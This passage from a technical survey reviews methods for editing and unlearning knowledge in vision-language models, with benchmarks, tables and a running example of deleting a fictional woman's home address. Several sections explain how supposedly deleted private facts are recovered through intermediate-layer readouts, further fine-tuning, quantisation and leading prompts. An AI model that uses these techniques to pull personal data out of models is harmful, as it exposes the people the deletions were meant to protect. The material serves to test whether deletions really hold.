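Only BLIP-2 improves much, and most of that improvement does not come from the worst-case variants. Generality on BLIP-2 already reached 92.00% with the original samples in place of the variants. The size of the perturbation also hardly matters. Generality on the captioning task stayed between 85.76% and 86.23% as ε ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, which is odd if the difficult variants make the edit more robust. A larger problem, shown in the last column, is that the edit changes the answers to more than nine in ten unrelated image questions on three of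 the four models, though the base editor already did so without ASAM. An editor that gives its new answer this widely will also score well on new photos of the right person.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning*, look for edits that hold when the distribution of inputs changes. Their method, ODEdit, minimises three terms together. The first is the usual loss on the new answer, and the second penalises changed answers to unrelated questions. The third is the distance between the model's internal states for the edited inputs (a and a′) and for reworded versions of them (b and b′):

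E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

The function k is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. With one vector on each side, the expression becomes 2 − 2k(a, b), which is 0 when the photo and its variant produce the same state and close to 2 when the states are far apart. ODEdit also penalises edits whose loss changes sharply from one kind of input to another. A small extra network adjusts the strength of this penalty during training.

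On BLIP-2, ODEdit raised UniKE's generality from 87.18% to 89.34%. Without the distance term, generality was 86.59%, so the gain depends on that term. On MiniGPT-4, ODEdit raised the generality of T-Patcher, an editor that adds neurons to the model, from 68.79% to 72.11%. It lowered WISE's generality on the same model from 100% to 97.50% but raised its image locality from 52.15% to 62.14%, which may be a good trade-off when the edit concerns a face. On LLaVA, WISE gained only 0.59 points in generality. ODEdit also needs much more memory, with 36.05 GB used instead of 14.75 GB when editing BLIP-2 with MEND.

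### How far an edit is proved to hold

Neither ASAM nor ODEdit proves a radius around the edited input within which the correction holds. Such a proof would need the margin m by which the new answer's score exceeds that of the next-best answer, and a bound L on how fast this margin can change as the internal vector changes. The new answer then keeps the highest score for every change δ to that vector with ‖δ‖ < m/L. For example, m = 2 and L = 50 would give a radius of 0.04.

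*Beyond Binary Edits* assumes a bound of this kind but does not calculate L. It also proposes a search for the largest perturbation that does not change the meaning of the model's output, as judged by a separate model. The search is run on the model before the edit. It tests only particular perturbations, so it cannot rule out a smaller one that changes the answer.

Su and colleagues' main proposition is that, for a suitable λ, the worst-case loss over all kinds of input equals the average loss plus λ times the penalty. Such a λ always exists when the penalty is positive, because it is the gap between the worst-case and average losses divided by the penalty. Calculating it requires already knowing the worst-case loss, so the maintainer cannot use the result to determine which photos the edit covers. Even a proved radius would help only if the internal vectors of Lind's other photos fell inside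 it.

### Deleting by name and deleting by photo

The most direct evidence on deletions comes from UNLINK-VL, the August 2026 benchmark in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* It tests on photos kept out of training, as GEMMU does, and rewords its questions, as the benchmark in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* does. It adds a controlled comparison between deleting a fact by name and deleting it by photo.

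The targets are 250 real entities, including people, landmarks, organisations, films and games, which the tested model families could recognise both by name and by picture. The facts about them come from Wikidata, a public database. For each model family, one of its models turned the facts into about 13,000 short passages for unlearning. The text version of a passage names the entity ("Taylor Swift was born in West Reading"), while the image version shows a photo and refers to "the person in the picture". The test has four parts:

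- 11,906 direct questions about the targets
- the same questions in other words
- 3,398 two-hop questions, which go through an intermediate entity
- 20,351 questions about 500 related entities that the model should still know

Each question has two versions, one with a name and one with a photo, so there are four combinations of training and test format. The table gives accuracy on the direct questions for Qwen3-VL-8B. "Full" means training changed all the weights, and "LoRA" means it changed only a low-rank adapter. DPO here trains the model to prefer a false statement to the true one.

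| Method | Text → text | Text → image | Image → image | Image → text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| Gradient ascent, full | 55.1% | 74.2% | 52.4% | 66.8% |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA | 67.2% | 79.0% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| DPO, full | 58.9% | 75.8% | 56.0% | 68.4% |
| DPO, LoRA | 68.5% | 79.6% | 67.1% | 74.6% |
| NPO, full | 49.8% | 71.0% | 45.2% | 62.9% |
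| NPO, LoRA | 62.0% | 75.4% | 58.4% | 69.2% |
| Refusal training, full | 52.9% | 72.6% | 48.8% | 64.3% |
| Refusal training, LoRA | 63.8% | 76.8% | 60.5% | 70.8% |

For every method, deleting knowledge by name carries over poorly to photos. After NPO with full training, for example, a model answered "I don't know the exact location" when asked where Taylor Swift was born, but "West Reading" when the question came with her photo.

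The accuracy on related entities makes this result even worse than it looks. The next table gives all four parts of the test for NPO with full training, before and after unlearning:

| Training → test | Direct | Reworded | Two-hop | Related entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text → text | 85.1% → 49.8% | 82.0% → 55.6% | 69.7% → 53.1% | 82.3% → 67.4% |
| Text → image | 82.6% → 71.0% | 79.4% → 69.4% | 66.9% → 61.8% | 80.8% → 68.9% |
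| Image → image | 82.6% → 45.2% | 79.4% → 53.8% | 66.9% → 50.7% | 80.8% → 66.1% |
| Image → text | 85.1% → 62.9% | 82.0% → 66.3% | 69.7% → 57.8% | 82.3% → 69.8% |

After text-only unlearning, the model's accuracy fell by 11.6 points on photos of the entities it was meant to forget and by 11.9 points on photos of entities it was meant to keep. The apparent carry-over from text to images is therefore general damage. Roughly the same is true of the other methods, none of which lowered accuracy on photos of the targets by more than 2.6 points beyond the loss on related entities. When the methods were trained on images and tested on text, this difference was 1.0 to 10.9 points, so unlearning does partly carry over from images to text.

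In the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, accuracy also fell more on the kind of question used in training. Training on text alone using NPO with LoRA lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 66.5% on text questions, but only from 85.9% to 78.8% on image questions. Training on images alone lowered it to 62.8% on image questions and 73.4% on text questions. The benchmark's experiments used text and images separately, so they don't show how well training on both would fix this.

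After unlearning, reworded questions recover some of the knowledge that direct questions miss. When training and testing both used text, the model scored 3.1 points lower on reworded questions than on direct ones before unlearning, and 5.8 points higher afterwards. The model had partly learned to avoid answering certain phrasings.

A two-hop question might ask in which city Mara Lind's employer has its headquarters. A right answer suggests that the model can still connect Lind to her employer, even if it no longer names the employer when asked directly. The paper concludes that models can recover forgotten knowledge in this way. The average scores are consistent with that, since accuracy fell less than half as much on two-hop questions as on direct ones. But the averages don't track individual facts, and a model can guess some of the final answers. To test this for Lind, the maintainer should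 pair each two-hop question with the direct question it depends on and look for cases where the model answers only the two-hop question correctly.

### Putting the picture back

A maintainer might still prefer to unlearn from text, because it takes less compute and leaves the vision encoder alone. In *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning to the language backbone using only text, then reconnected the backbone to the unchanged visual parts. The backbone often failed text-only questions about the forget set, but the complete model succeeded again when it also received the picture.

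Their task was to classify memes, for example as hateful or not hateful, after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The forget set was a group of memes with similar text. The recovery is harder to interpret than in UNLINK-VL because the picture can itself provide evidence that a meme is hateful, so the model may be judging the meme anew without recalling anything. A photo of Mara Lind does not normally show where she lives, so a correct address would be much stronger evidence of stored knowledge.

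The proposed remedy prepares the backbone in advance so that later text-only unlearning also works with pictures. It uses two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, start from weights θ and take four unlearning steps with text only, which gives θ₄.
2. In the outer loop, put θ₄ into the complete model and measure how well it forgets and retains on inputs with pictures.
3. Adjust the starting weights θ to improve that result, with gradients that pass back through all four inner steps.

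The maintainer then needs only the inner loop to handle a new request. On the hateful memes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with this preparation classified 20.78% of the forget set correctly when given the pictures, down from 90.62% before unlearning. Accuracy on retained memes fell from 92.61% to 72.32%. Gradient difference cut accuracy on the forget set to 0.87%, but also left it at only 31.16% on the retained memes.

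With two possible labels, 20.78% is well below chance, so it is as suspect as the very low scores in earlier tests. Preparing on one forget set usually helped with a different one, but it helped less on a second collection, of Covid memes, when Qwen saw the pictures. Liu and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that other prompts or images won't recover the content.

### Removing rumours

Handling misinformation combines the two jobs, because the maintainer wants to remove the false claim and keep the true facts about the same person. *OFFSIDE* (2025) tests this with transfer rumours about 80 Premier League footballers. Each player has eight photos, one of which is paired with a rumour. Each photo has eight questions about facts shared by all of that player's photos, such as height, and six about the transfer details specific to that photo. The models first learn all the information, including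 the rumours, through fine-tuning, and then undergo unlearning.

The table gives the results of using the method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to try to remove all 14 answers attached to each rumour photo. GPT-4o rated how well the open answers agreed with the target answer, out of 10. The last column gives the rating after further fine-tuning on one new photo per player, paired with correct information.

| Method | Open answers, forget set | Multiple choice, forget set | Open answers, retain set | Open answers, forget set, after further training |
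|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the rumours | 3.67 | 49.4% | 3.69 | – |
| After learning the rumours | 9.86 | 64.4% | 9.83 | 8.36 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.97 | 62.7% | 5.34 | 8.49 |
| Gradient difference | 6.56 | 23.5% | 8.47 | 7.87 |
| KL minimisation | 0.57 | 65.0% | 9.20 | 4.55 |
| Refusal training | 1.59 | 62.9% | 9.65 | 8.23 |
| NPO | 8.41 | 62.1% | 8.81 | 7.95 |

KL minimisation and refusal training look successful on open questions, but they hardly change accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Gradient difference lowers multiple-choice accuracy to near chance, but the model still answers open questions fairly well. A test that used only one format would have missed at least one of these failures.

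Eight of the 14 multiple-choice questions ask for facts that the retain set still teaches through the player's other photos, which explains part of the score. A second experiment, on the 3B model, removed only the six answers about the rumour. Refusal training lowered the rating of open answers from 6.40 to 2.85, but multiple-choice accuracy rose from 56.5% to 59.6%. The model could still pick out the rumour when it appeared among the options. The rating for facts the model should have kept also fell slightly, from 8.74 to 7.97.

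*OFFSIDE* concludes from the last column that the methods only conceal the rumours. That conclusion is too strong for KL minimisation. Its score of 0.57 is well below the 3.67 of a model that had never seen the rumours, and GPT-4o gave 0 only to incomprehensible text, so many of the answers must have been gibberish. The later rise to 4.55 may largely reflect the model writing intelligible sentences again. The rise from 1.59 to 8.23 after refusal training is stronger evidence of concealment, but the further training also covered the shared facts, and the rating does not separate them from the rumours.

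Text-only unlearning again failed to remove what the models had learned with photos. All the methods also failed when the rumour appeared in the picture itself, because the model used what it saw. A model that had never learned the rumour would do the same, so this result does not show a failure to forget. If a photo shows Mara Lind in front of a door with a legible house number and street sign, no change to the model's stored facts will stop it from reading the address. A service would need a separate rule against giving addresses from photos.

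### Facts in the written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a fact missing from the answer may still appear in those steps. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues) reports this in text-only reasoning models. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to models that reason about images. It adds reasoning chains to MLLMU-Bench and measures how much private information remains in the reasoning after unlearning.

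Standard unlearning methods leaked severely, and methods designed for vision-language models did not solve the problem. The supplemental material gives an example with Alexis Thatcher, a fictional marine biologist whose hobby is scuba diving. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, the model's final answer to a question about her hobby was "I cannot answer," which would count as a success in a test that scored only final answers. But the model's reasoning had already given her name, profession and university.

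Hongji Li and colleagues propose R-MUSE, which changes the model's internal states while it generates text. It finds a direction in those states associated with refusing questions about the forget set, and removes the part that overlaps with general reasoning. When a question does not look like general reasoning, R-MUSE shifts the internal states towards the remaining direction. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered accuracy on the forget set from about 51.7% to 20.5% and left accuracy on the retain set almost unchanged at 45.9%. *LEMUR* (2026) also intervenes during generation, using the model's uncertainty about each next token to detect a likely leak and then redirecting the reasoning towards the image.

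Unlike the recognition test described earlier, a test for the address should therefore let the model reason at any length. The maintainer should search all of that reasoning for the street, the tram stop and any other clue to the address. R-MUSE and LEMUR can reduce what this search finds, but neither removes anything from the weights.

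## Testing for knowledge left in the weights

Suppose the model no longer gives Mara Lind's address, whatever photo or wording the maintainer tries. If the weights are public, a stranger may still be able to recover the address by reading the model's internal states, training the model further or storing it at lower numerical precision. Researchers have recovered supposedly deleted knowledge in all three ways.

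A model can hold a fact without stating it because later layers can suppress what earlier layers retrieve. Each layer adds its output to the state it receives, so if the middle layers still retrieve the street name, a single later layer can keep it out of the answer by lowering its score. The earlier layers don't have to change, which is also why correcting a name in a late layer can leave the old recognition in place.

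### Reading candidate answers from intermediate layers

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020, shows which answers a model is leaning towards partway through the computation. Normally only the final state becomes a set of probabilities. The model multiplies it by an output matrix U, which has one row per token, and applies the softmax function, which turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The lens does the same with the state h_ℓ after an earlier layer ℓ:

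p_ℓ = softmax(U h_ℓ)

Real models also rescale the state first, but this example omits that step. Suppose there are only three tokens, "Harbour", "Mill" and "Sorry", whose rows in U are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). After layer 20 the state is (2, 1). The later layers add (−4, 2), so the final state is (−2, 3).

| Token | Score at layer 20 | Probability at layer 20 | Final score | Final probability |
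|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 2 | 70.5% | −2 | 0.1% |
| Mill | 1 | 25.9% | 3 | 11.9% |
| Sorry | −1 | 3.5% | 5 | 88.0% |

The model's answer begins with "Sorry", but anyone who applies the lens at layer 20 finds "Harbour" at the top of the list.

The lens can miss a fact because it detects only information that U can decode. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the internal states, might still find the street name. The lens can also give a false positive. A question about where somebody lives makes street names likely whoever the person is, so the maintainer should ask the same question about other women. If "Harbour" ranks just as high for them, its rank is no evidence that the model stores Lind's address.

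### What deletion edits leave behind

*Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* uses the lens to test deletions in a vision-language model. Its benchmark, UnLOK-VQA, takes 500 questions about pictures from the OK-VQA dataset. Each answer is a single token that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave correctly before the deletion. The researchers deleted the answers by training a rank-one adapter on one MLP matrix in layer 7. They chose that layer by trial and error, looking for edits that greatly reduced the answer's probability and barely affected answers to random other questions.

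An extraction succeeds if the deleted answer is among 20 candidates. This test is looser than asking for one answer, but it is realistic because a stranger with 20 possible addresses could check them all.

The paper compares six training objectives:

- **Empty answer** trains the model to give a reply such as "I don't know".
- **False answer** trains it to give a specific wrong answer.
- **Fact erasure** lowers the probability of the right answer.
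- **Fact erasure with rewording** does this for reworded questions too.
- **Maximum entropy** makes the lens probabilities at chosen layers, and the final ones, as even as possible.
- **Head projection** keeps the right answer out of the top candidates at chosen layers and in the final output.

The table shows how often three kinds of test recovered the answer. The first collects the lens's most probable tokens at each layer. The second collects tokens whose lens probability changes sharply from one layer to the next. The third changes both the picture and the wording of the question, and uses only the model's answers.

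| Objective | Top tokens in hidden layers | Sharp changes between layers | New picture and wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | 77.7% | 93.0% | 78.9% |
| False answer | 42.3% | 47.7% | 48.5% |
| Fact erasure | 30.0% | 29.6% | 45.5% |
| Fact erasure with rewording | 15.9% | 19.5% | 32.2% |
| Maximum entropy | 18.5% | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| Head projection | 3.6% | 13.3% | 15.7% |

On the original question and picture, all six objectives appear successful, reducing the probability of the right answer by 88% to nearly 100%. The empty-answer objective reduces it by 96.5%, yet the lens still recovers most of the deleted answers. This is the best available evidence on refusal edits for questions about photos. The edit only has to make one reply more likely than the others, so the layers that retrieve the fact can keep retrieving it.

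Some of these recoveries may not come from stored knowledge. One sample question asks what kind of habitat a picture shows, and the answer is "forest". A model can recognize trees in the picture, so "forest" could be among its 20 candidates even if its training data included nothing about that picture. The paper has no reference model to show how often this happens. The differences between objectives are more informative than the absolute rates, because all the objectives were tested on the same questions.

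### How far to trust the best result

Head projection's 3.6% is the least convincing number in its row, because the objective trains the model to keep the answer out of the lens's top candidates and the test checks those same candidates. A related test, based on changes between layers, still recovers 13.3%, but it is not independent either because it uses the same lens.

Head projection's 15.7% recovery rate on new pictures and wordings is more meaningful because that test uses only the model's answers. About one deleted fact in six comes back, which is still clearly better than the 45.5% for fact erasure. Both kinds of test are necessary, because maximum entropy does much better than fact erasure in the hidden layers but hardly any better on new pictures and wordings. Probes trained on the edited model would be a fairer test of head projection, but the paper does not include any.

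Some of the paper's figures also disagree with each other. For the hardest rewordings of the question, with the original picture, the main results and a separate breakdown by difficulty give different recovery rates:

| Objective | Main results | Breakdown by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | 79.3% | 34.3% |
| Fact erasure | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Head projection | 10.1% | 14.6% |

This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that changing the picture and the question together recovers more than changing either alone. In the main results, the combined test beats rewording alone by 6.5 points for fact erasure, but in the breakdown, rewording alone does slightly better (46.3% against 45.5%).

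### Where to edit, and whether size helps

The researchers also applied head projection to the projector instead of the backbone. New pictures and wordings then recovered 57.3% of the answers, compared with 15.7% after the backbone edit. The lens recovered 20.5%, compared with 3.6%. The researchers suggest that the backbone holds most of the information. This fits the distinction between recognition and facts, because editing the projector can change what the backbone receives from a picture but can't delete a fact stored in the backbone.

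For Mara Lind, this means editing the backbone to delete her address, even though the projector may be the better place to correct her name. The size of the gap is less certain, because head projection is defined by the backbone's internal states and so may be a poor objective for training a projector.

Deleted knowledge was harder to recover from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 than from the 7-billion version, whether through the hidden layers or with new pictures and wordings. The paper suggests that larger models may be safer to delete from. But it tested only two sizes and one objective, fact erasure. It also edited layer 9 in the larger model and layer 7 in the smaller one, so size was not the only difference between them.

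### Lost knowledge or a broken connection

A vision-language model can fail a photo question because the fact is gone or because the image no longer leads to it. *VL-Eraser* (2026) separates these cases with two checks. It measures forgetting as

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

Suppose a model answered 50% of photo questions about some people correctly before unlearning and 20% afterwards, for a forget quality of 0.6. The first check is to ask about the same people in text only. If the model still answers correctly, the facts are still in the backbone. The second check is to restore the original projector and repeat the photo questions. If accuracy returns to 45%, forget quality drops to 0.1, and most of the apparent forgetting came from the changed projector.

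*VL-Eraser* runs these checks on gradient ascent and concludes that the usual methods tend to disrupt the alignment between images and text and remove the unwanted knowledge only partially. Its own method copies that knowledge into a low-rank adapter, then subtracts the adapter from the model.

Both checks are better at showing that unlearning failed than that it succeeded. Liu and colleagues found that a backbone that fails text-only questions may still answer them when given the picture. Restoring the original projector can also miss surviving knowledge. If the backbone adapted to the changed projector during unlearning, it may no longer work with the original, and accuracy would stay low even if the knowledge remained. The formula also gives a perfect score of 1 to a model that answers every question with gibberish.

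### Corrections that revert

A prompt can bring back the original fact after an edit, without access to the weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but returns to the old one in certain contexts. For example, they edit a text-only model to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. The edit fails when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the plain question in the prompt.

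They tested seven editing methods on three text-only models. The table gives results for four of the methods on Llama-3-8B when either an encyclopedia summary of the old answer or a question mentioning that answer came first.

| Method | New answer to the plain question | Old answer after a summary | Old answer after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 98–100% | 35.2% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 100% | 55.0% | 38.4% |
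| MEMIT | 100% | 52.8% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 72.5% | 34.5% |

These percentages show that edits can revert often even when the model scores perfectly on the plain question. They do not measure how often edits revert in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test from cases that had already shown the problem.

To find the cause, Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last position of the prompt. In the later layers, the MLPs lowered the probability of the old answer, while certain attention modules raised it. When the researchers copied later-layer internal states from runs with the extra text into runs without it, the old answer overtook the new one. They conclude that particular attention heads, the parallel units within an attention module, still encode the old knowledge. They found similar patterns in unlearned models that had not really forgotten. ROME, MEMIT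 and AlphaEdit change only MLP weights, so the model could plausibly still retrieve the old fact through attention.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the effect is that the model copies the old answer from the added text, since attention can copy words from earlier in a prompt. Testing the same edits with a third person's name in the added text would help separate copying from recall.

The difference matters for deletion, since a stranger who has to type Mara Lind's address into the prompt already knows it. It matters less for the correction, because a user may well upload her photo and write "Isn't that Ines Korda?", and the model should still answer "Mara Lind", whatever might cause it to return to the old name. The maintainer should therefore also test the correction with questions that suggest the old name.

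### Training the model again

People often fine-tune public models, so a deletion has to survive further training. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether deletions made with 13 unlearning methods did so in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model had to forget the faces of three public figures, including the football manager Alex Ferguson, and remember those of seven others. They then trained it again on some of the photos of the three, using the original model's answers as labels.

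The table gives the share of photos for which the model named the person. One per cent of the training photos is about 12 pictures. SLUG changes a single layer, while RAZOR and HFRU change the vision encoder. UNDIAL lowers the probabilities the model gives to the right answers, then trains the model on the adjusted probabilities.

| Method | Forgotten people: after unlearning | After 1% of photos | After 25% | Retained people: after unlearning | After 1% | After 25% |
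|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 4.3% | 87.0% | 97.0% | 21.3% | 82.0% | 59.7% |
| RAZOR | 6.0% | 78.3% | 95.0% | 40.3% | 82.7% | 20.6% |
| UNDIAL | 0.3% | 14.7% | 96.3% | 2.7% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| HFRU | 0.3% | 15.7% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 47.0% |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0% | 0.3% | 45.3% | 86.9% | 85.9% | 87.9% |
| NPO | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

Before unlearning, the model named the forgotten people in 77.3% of photos and the retained people in 81.1%.

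Lin and colleagues conclude that many methods hide knowledge without fully removing it. The best evidence is in the columns for retained people. After SLUG, the model could name the seven retained men in only 21.3% of their photos. Training on a dozen photos of three other men raised this to 82.0%. Those photos can't have taught the model the seven names, so the names must still have been in its weights. SLUG had apparently suppressed the naming of people in general.

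The results after training on 25% of the photos are weaker evidence, because by then the model had been trained on about 300 labelled photos of three men, which might be enough to teach the names to a model that had never learned them. The lower scores for retained people after HFRU and RAZOR suggest that the model may also have begun giving the three names to other men. NPO shows no recovery even after training on 75% of the photos, but it left the model hardly able to name anyone, so the forgetting was not selective. MMUnlearner does best among the methods that leave the model usable, since the forgotten names did not return even after training on 10% of the photos.

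Lin and colleagues also trained on unrelated pictures, using up to 1,000 images from PACS, a collection that shares no people with the test. This did not bring back the forgotten names, but it damaged recognition of the retained people. In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, by contrast, fine-tuning on unrelated data after fact erasure raised the lens's recovery rate from 30.0% to 41.2%. For head projection, the rate rose from 3.6% to 12.1% in the main results, though the comparison with the projector gives only 5.2% for what appears to be the same test.

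The two findings are compatible because Lin and colleagues counted names in the model's answers, while the other test checked its hidden layers for 20 candidates. Unrelated training may make a fact easier to read from the hidden layers without making the model state it. Maintainers who publish weights should therefore repeat the lens test after a round of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Storing the model at lower precision

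Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and rounding can erase small changes. Suppose neighbouring values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.51. Both round to 0.5, so the quantised model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning.

More generally, let the values be a distance s apart and let unlearning move each weight by d. If the original weights are spread evenly between the values, the share of weights that end up unchanged after rounding is

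1 − d/s, for d smaller than s

With s = 0.1 and d = 0.01, rounding cancels the change in 90% of the weights. Eight bits give 256 values over the same range, about 0.006 apart, so rounding never cancels a change of 0.01.

Quantising an unlearned model can undo much of the forgetting. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested this on text-only models, using unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities. At full precision, the unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After 4-bit quantisation, they retained 83%. Such methods tend to use small learning rates, which keep the weights close to the originals.

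Later results are more mixed. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) tested a method that redirects the model's internal states and was expected to withstand quantisation better. Four-bit quantisation had only a marginal effect on forgetting in Llama-2-7B and none in Gemma-7B, and it increased forgetting in Qwen2-7B. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested another method. After 4-bit quantisation, the score for remembered facts rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 on news articles but fell by 5.4 points to 25.5 on books.

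Knowledge that quantisation does not recover may still return with further training. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent lowered the score of Yi-6B, a text-only model, from 78.9 to 0. Quantisation, altered prompts and worked examples recovered almost nothing, but further training brought the score back to 78.2.

For vision-language models, the main evidence comes from Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*. They made a range of unlearned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, excluded those that had lost too much general ability, and checked whether each measure of forgetting gave stable results after 4-bit quantisation. On a scale where 1 is best, two measures of the word overlap between the model's answers and the true ones scored 0.99 and above, so quantisation seems to have restored few correct answers. A measure that compares the model with one that never saw the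 facts scored only 0.70, so changes that do not show in the answers may be more common.

A maintainer should test the model at every precision in which people are likely to use it. A separate adapter kept at full precision is not rounded, but it is easy to remove. If the adapter is merged into the weights, its small changes may be lost when the weights are rounded. Someone with both the original and the changed weights may also be able to work out what the maintainer changed, a risk discussed in the next section.

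### What recovery proves

Researchers often treat any recovery of forgotten knowledge as proof that it was still in the weights. Chen and colleagues also require a comparison with a reference model that never saw the data, as the definition of concept removal does. When the test involves further training, both models should get the same number of examples and steps. The examples should relate to the forgotten subject but exclude the test questions and answers.

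Suppose such training raises the unlearned model's accuracy from 5% to 60%. If the reference goes from 5% to 50%, most of the rise is ordinary learning. If the reference reaches only 10%, ordinary learning doesn't explain about 50 points of the rise, and knowledge left in the weights is the obvious explanation. Lin and colleagues had no such reference, so the return of the seven retained names is better evidence than the return of the three forgotten ones. Probes need the same control, because a classifier might pick up patterns that any model would have.

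Comparison with a model that never saw the facts can change how a whole test is judged. Chen and colleagues combined resistance to quantisation, further training and probing into a single score, using the fictional people in MLLMU-Bench. A model that had learned the facts and undergone no unlearning scored 0.835, and one that had never seen them scored 0.839. These scores are too close for the test to show whether unlearning removed anything. Gradient ascent scored 0.996, but only because it had damaged the model so badly that its score for general usefulness fell from 0.421 to 0.066.

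The benchmark may be part of the problem, since Khan and colleagues found that one training recipe barely taught models the facts it was meant to teach. The choice of measure also matters. Chen and colleagues trained one group of models with the target facts and another without them, then calculated how well each measure distinguished the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

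| Measure | Separation of the two groups |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.604 |
| Fill-in-the-blank accuracy | 0.626 |
| Word overlap with the true answer (BLEU) | 0.910 |
| Statistical comparison with a reference model (KS test) | 0.991 |

Multiple-choice accuracy is the most common measure in research on unlearning in vision-language models, but it is the weakest of the four. The KS test compares how much more likely the changed model and a reference model are to give right answers than wrong ones. It does best, but maintainers can't use it without a reference model. Word overlap in open answers is the most practical choice, though it can miss a correct fact that is worded differently.

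Recovery harms Mara Lind if it gives a stranger her address, whether or not it proves that the weights still held it. A stranger who has to train the model on the address to get it back learns nothing new. But if training on her employer, her neighbourhood or other people's addresses is enough, the stranger learns where she lives, even if the model inferred the answer.

To test for this, the maintainer can give the model the same kind of related facts about Lind and about people who were absent from the training data, leaving out the addresses, and then compare them again. The test should include open questions because multiple-choice tests can be weak. If the model does clearly better for Lind than for the others, something about her address is probably still in the weights.

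## Keeping, stacking and withdrawing edits

People keep requesting changes to a model while it is in use. After dealing with Mara Lind's photo and address, the maintainer may have to correct the name of a mislabelled building, delete a patient's diagnosis and withdraw an earlier correction that was wrong. Each new change can damage the earlier ones, and an edit may be hard to remove even if it was easy to make.

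### Why many edits wear a model down

Most weight edits add an update to a matrix, so after t edits the matrix is

W_t = W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_t

Each edit also affects the model's outputs for other inputs with overlapping keys, so the 50th edit in a sequence disturbs the answers changed by the first 49, as well as the model's original knowledge.

How quickly this adds up depends on whether the updates point the same way. Take n updates of equal size a, and let c be the cosine similarity between any two of them. Their sum has size

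a√(n + n(n − 1)c)

For 100 updates, that is 10a if they are unrelated (c = 0), 33a if c = 0.1, and 100a if they all point the same way (c = 1).

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, tracked ten consecutive MEND edits to BLIP-2. The first few edits changed different weights, but later ones kept changing the same small set, which the paper calls an "edit core", mostly in the same direction. The model's internal states for unrelated inputs also drifted.

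Editors such as AlphaEdit use statistics of the model's keys to protect old knowledge. In early layers, image vectors vary much more than text vectors, so they dominate statistics pooled over both, and text knowledge gets less protection.

### An editor for a stream of corrections

Siyuan Li and colleagues designed M-ORE to deal with both problems. Like a low-rank adapter, it adds a product BA to each edited matrix, but A stays fixed and its rows are perpendicular unit vectors. Each edit changes only B:

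ΔB = −ηG(I + S)⁻¹

Here G is the gradient of the loss on the new answer, η is the step size, and S records which directions earlier edits used. S starts as λI. After each edit it gains a term zzᵀ, where z is the average key for that step, expressed in A's coordinates. With λ = 1, the formula multiplies the step by 1/2 in an unused direction and by 1/11 in a direction that nine earlier edits used with a z of length one. This steers new edits toward unused directions, but a second correction to the same photo would also get a smaller step. The projector and each text layer have their own S, which keeps image statistics out of the text layers. M-ORE updates the inverse matrix directly, so the hundredth edit takes no more computation than the second.

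The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 on E-VQA. LiveEdit creates a small adapter for every edit and chooses among them when a question arrives.

| Method | Reliability, 1 edit | Reliability, 100 edits | Image generality, 100 edits | Image locality, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last backbone layer | 95.7% | 74.6% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 95.0% | 85.7% | 67.0% | 46.2% |
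| MEND | 95.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 61.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.6% | 71.3% | 70.7% | 77.7% |
| SERAC | 90.0% | 87.7% | 67.1% | 20.8% |
| LiveEdit | 93.4% | 90.2% | 81.5% | 95.3% |
| M-ORE | 100.0% | 97.4% | 85.4% | 91.9% |

MEND was among the better methods for single corrections, but it performs very poorly over a long series of them. AlphaEdit's score barely declines, but it starts low. M-ORE works much better when A is kept fixed. Letting A change during 100 caption edits lowered the average score from 90.7 to 72.6.

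The locality scores compare the model with its state just before the latest edit, not with the original, so slow drift over 100 edits could go undetected. With MEND on BLIP-2, text locality rose from 60.6% after one edit to 90.4% after 100, while reliability fell from 100% to 1%, possibly because a broken model changes little from one edit to the next. Better evidence for M-ORE's stability is that, after 500 edits to LLaVA, the internal states for unrelated inputs still largely overlapped with those from before editing.

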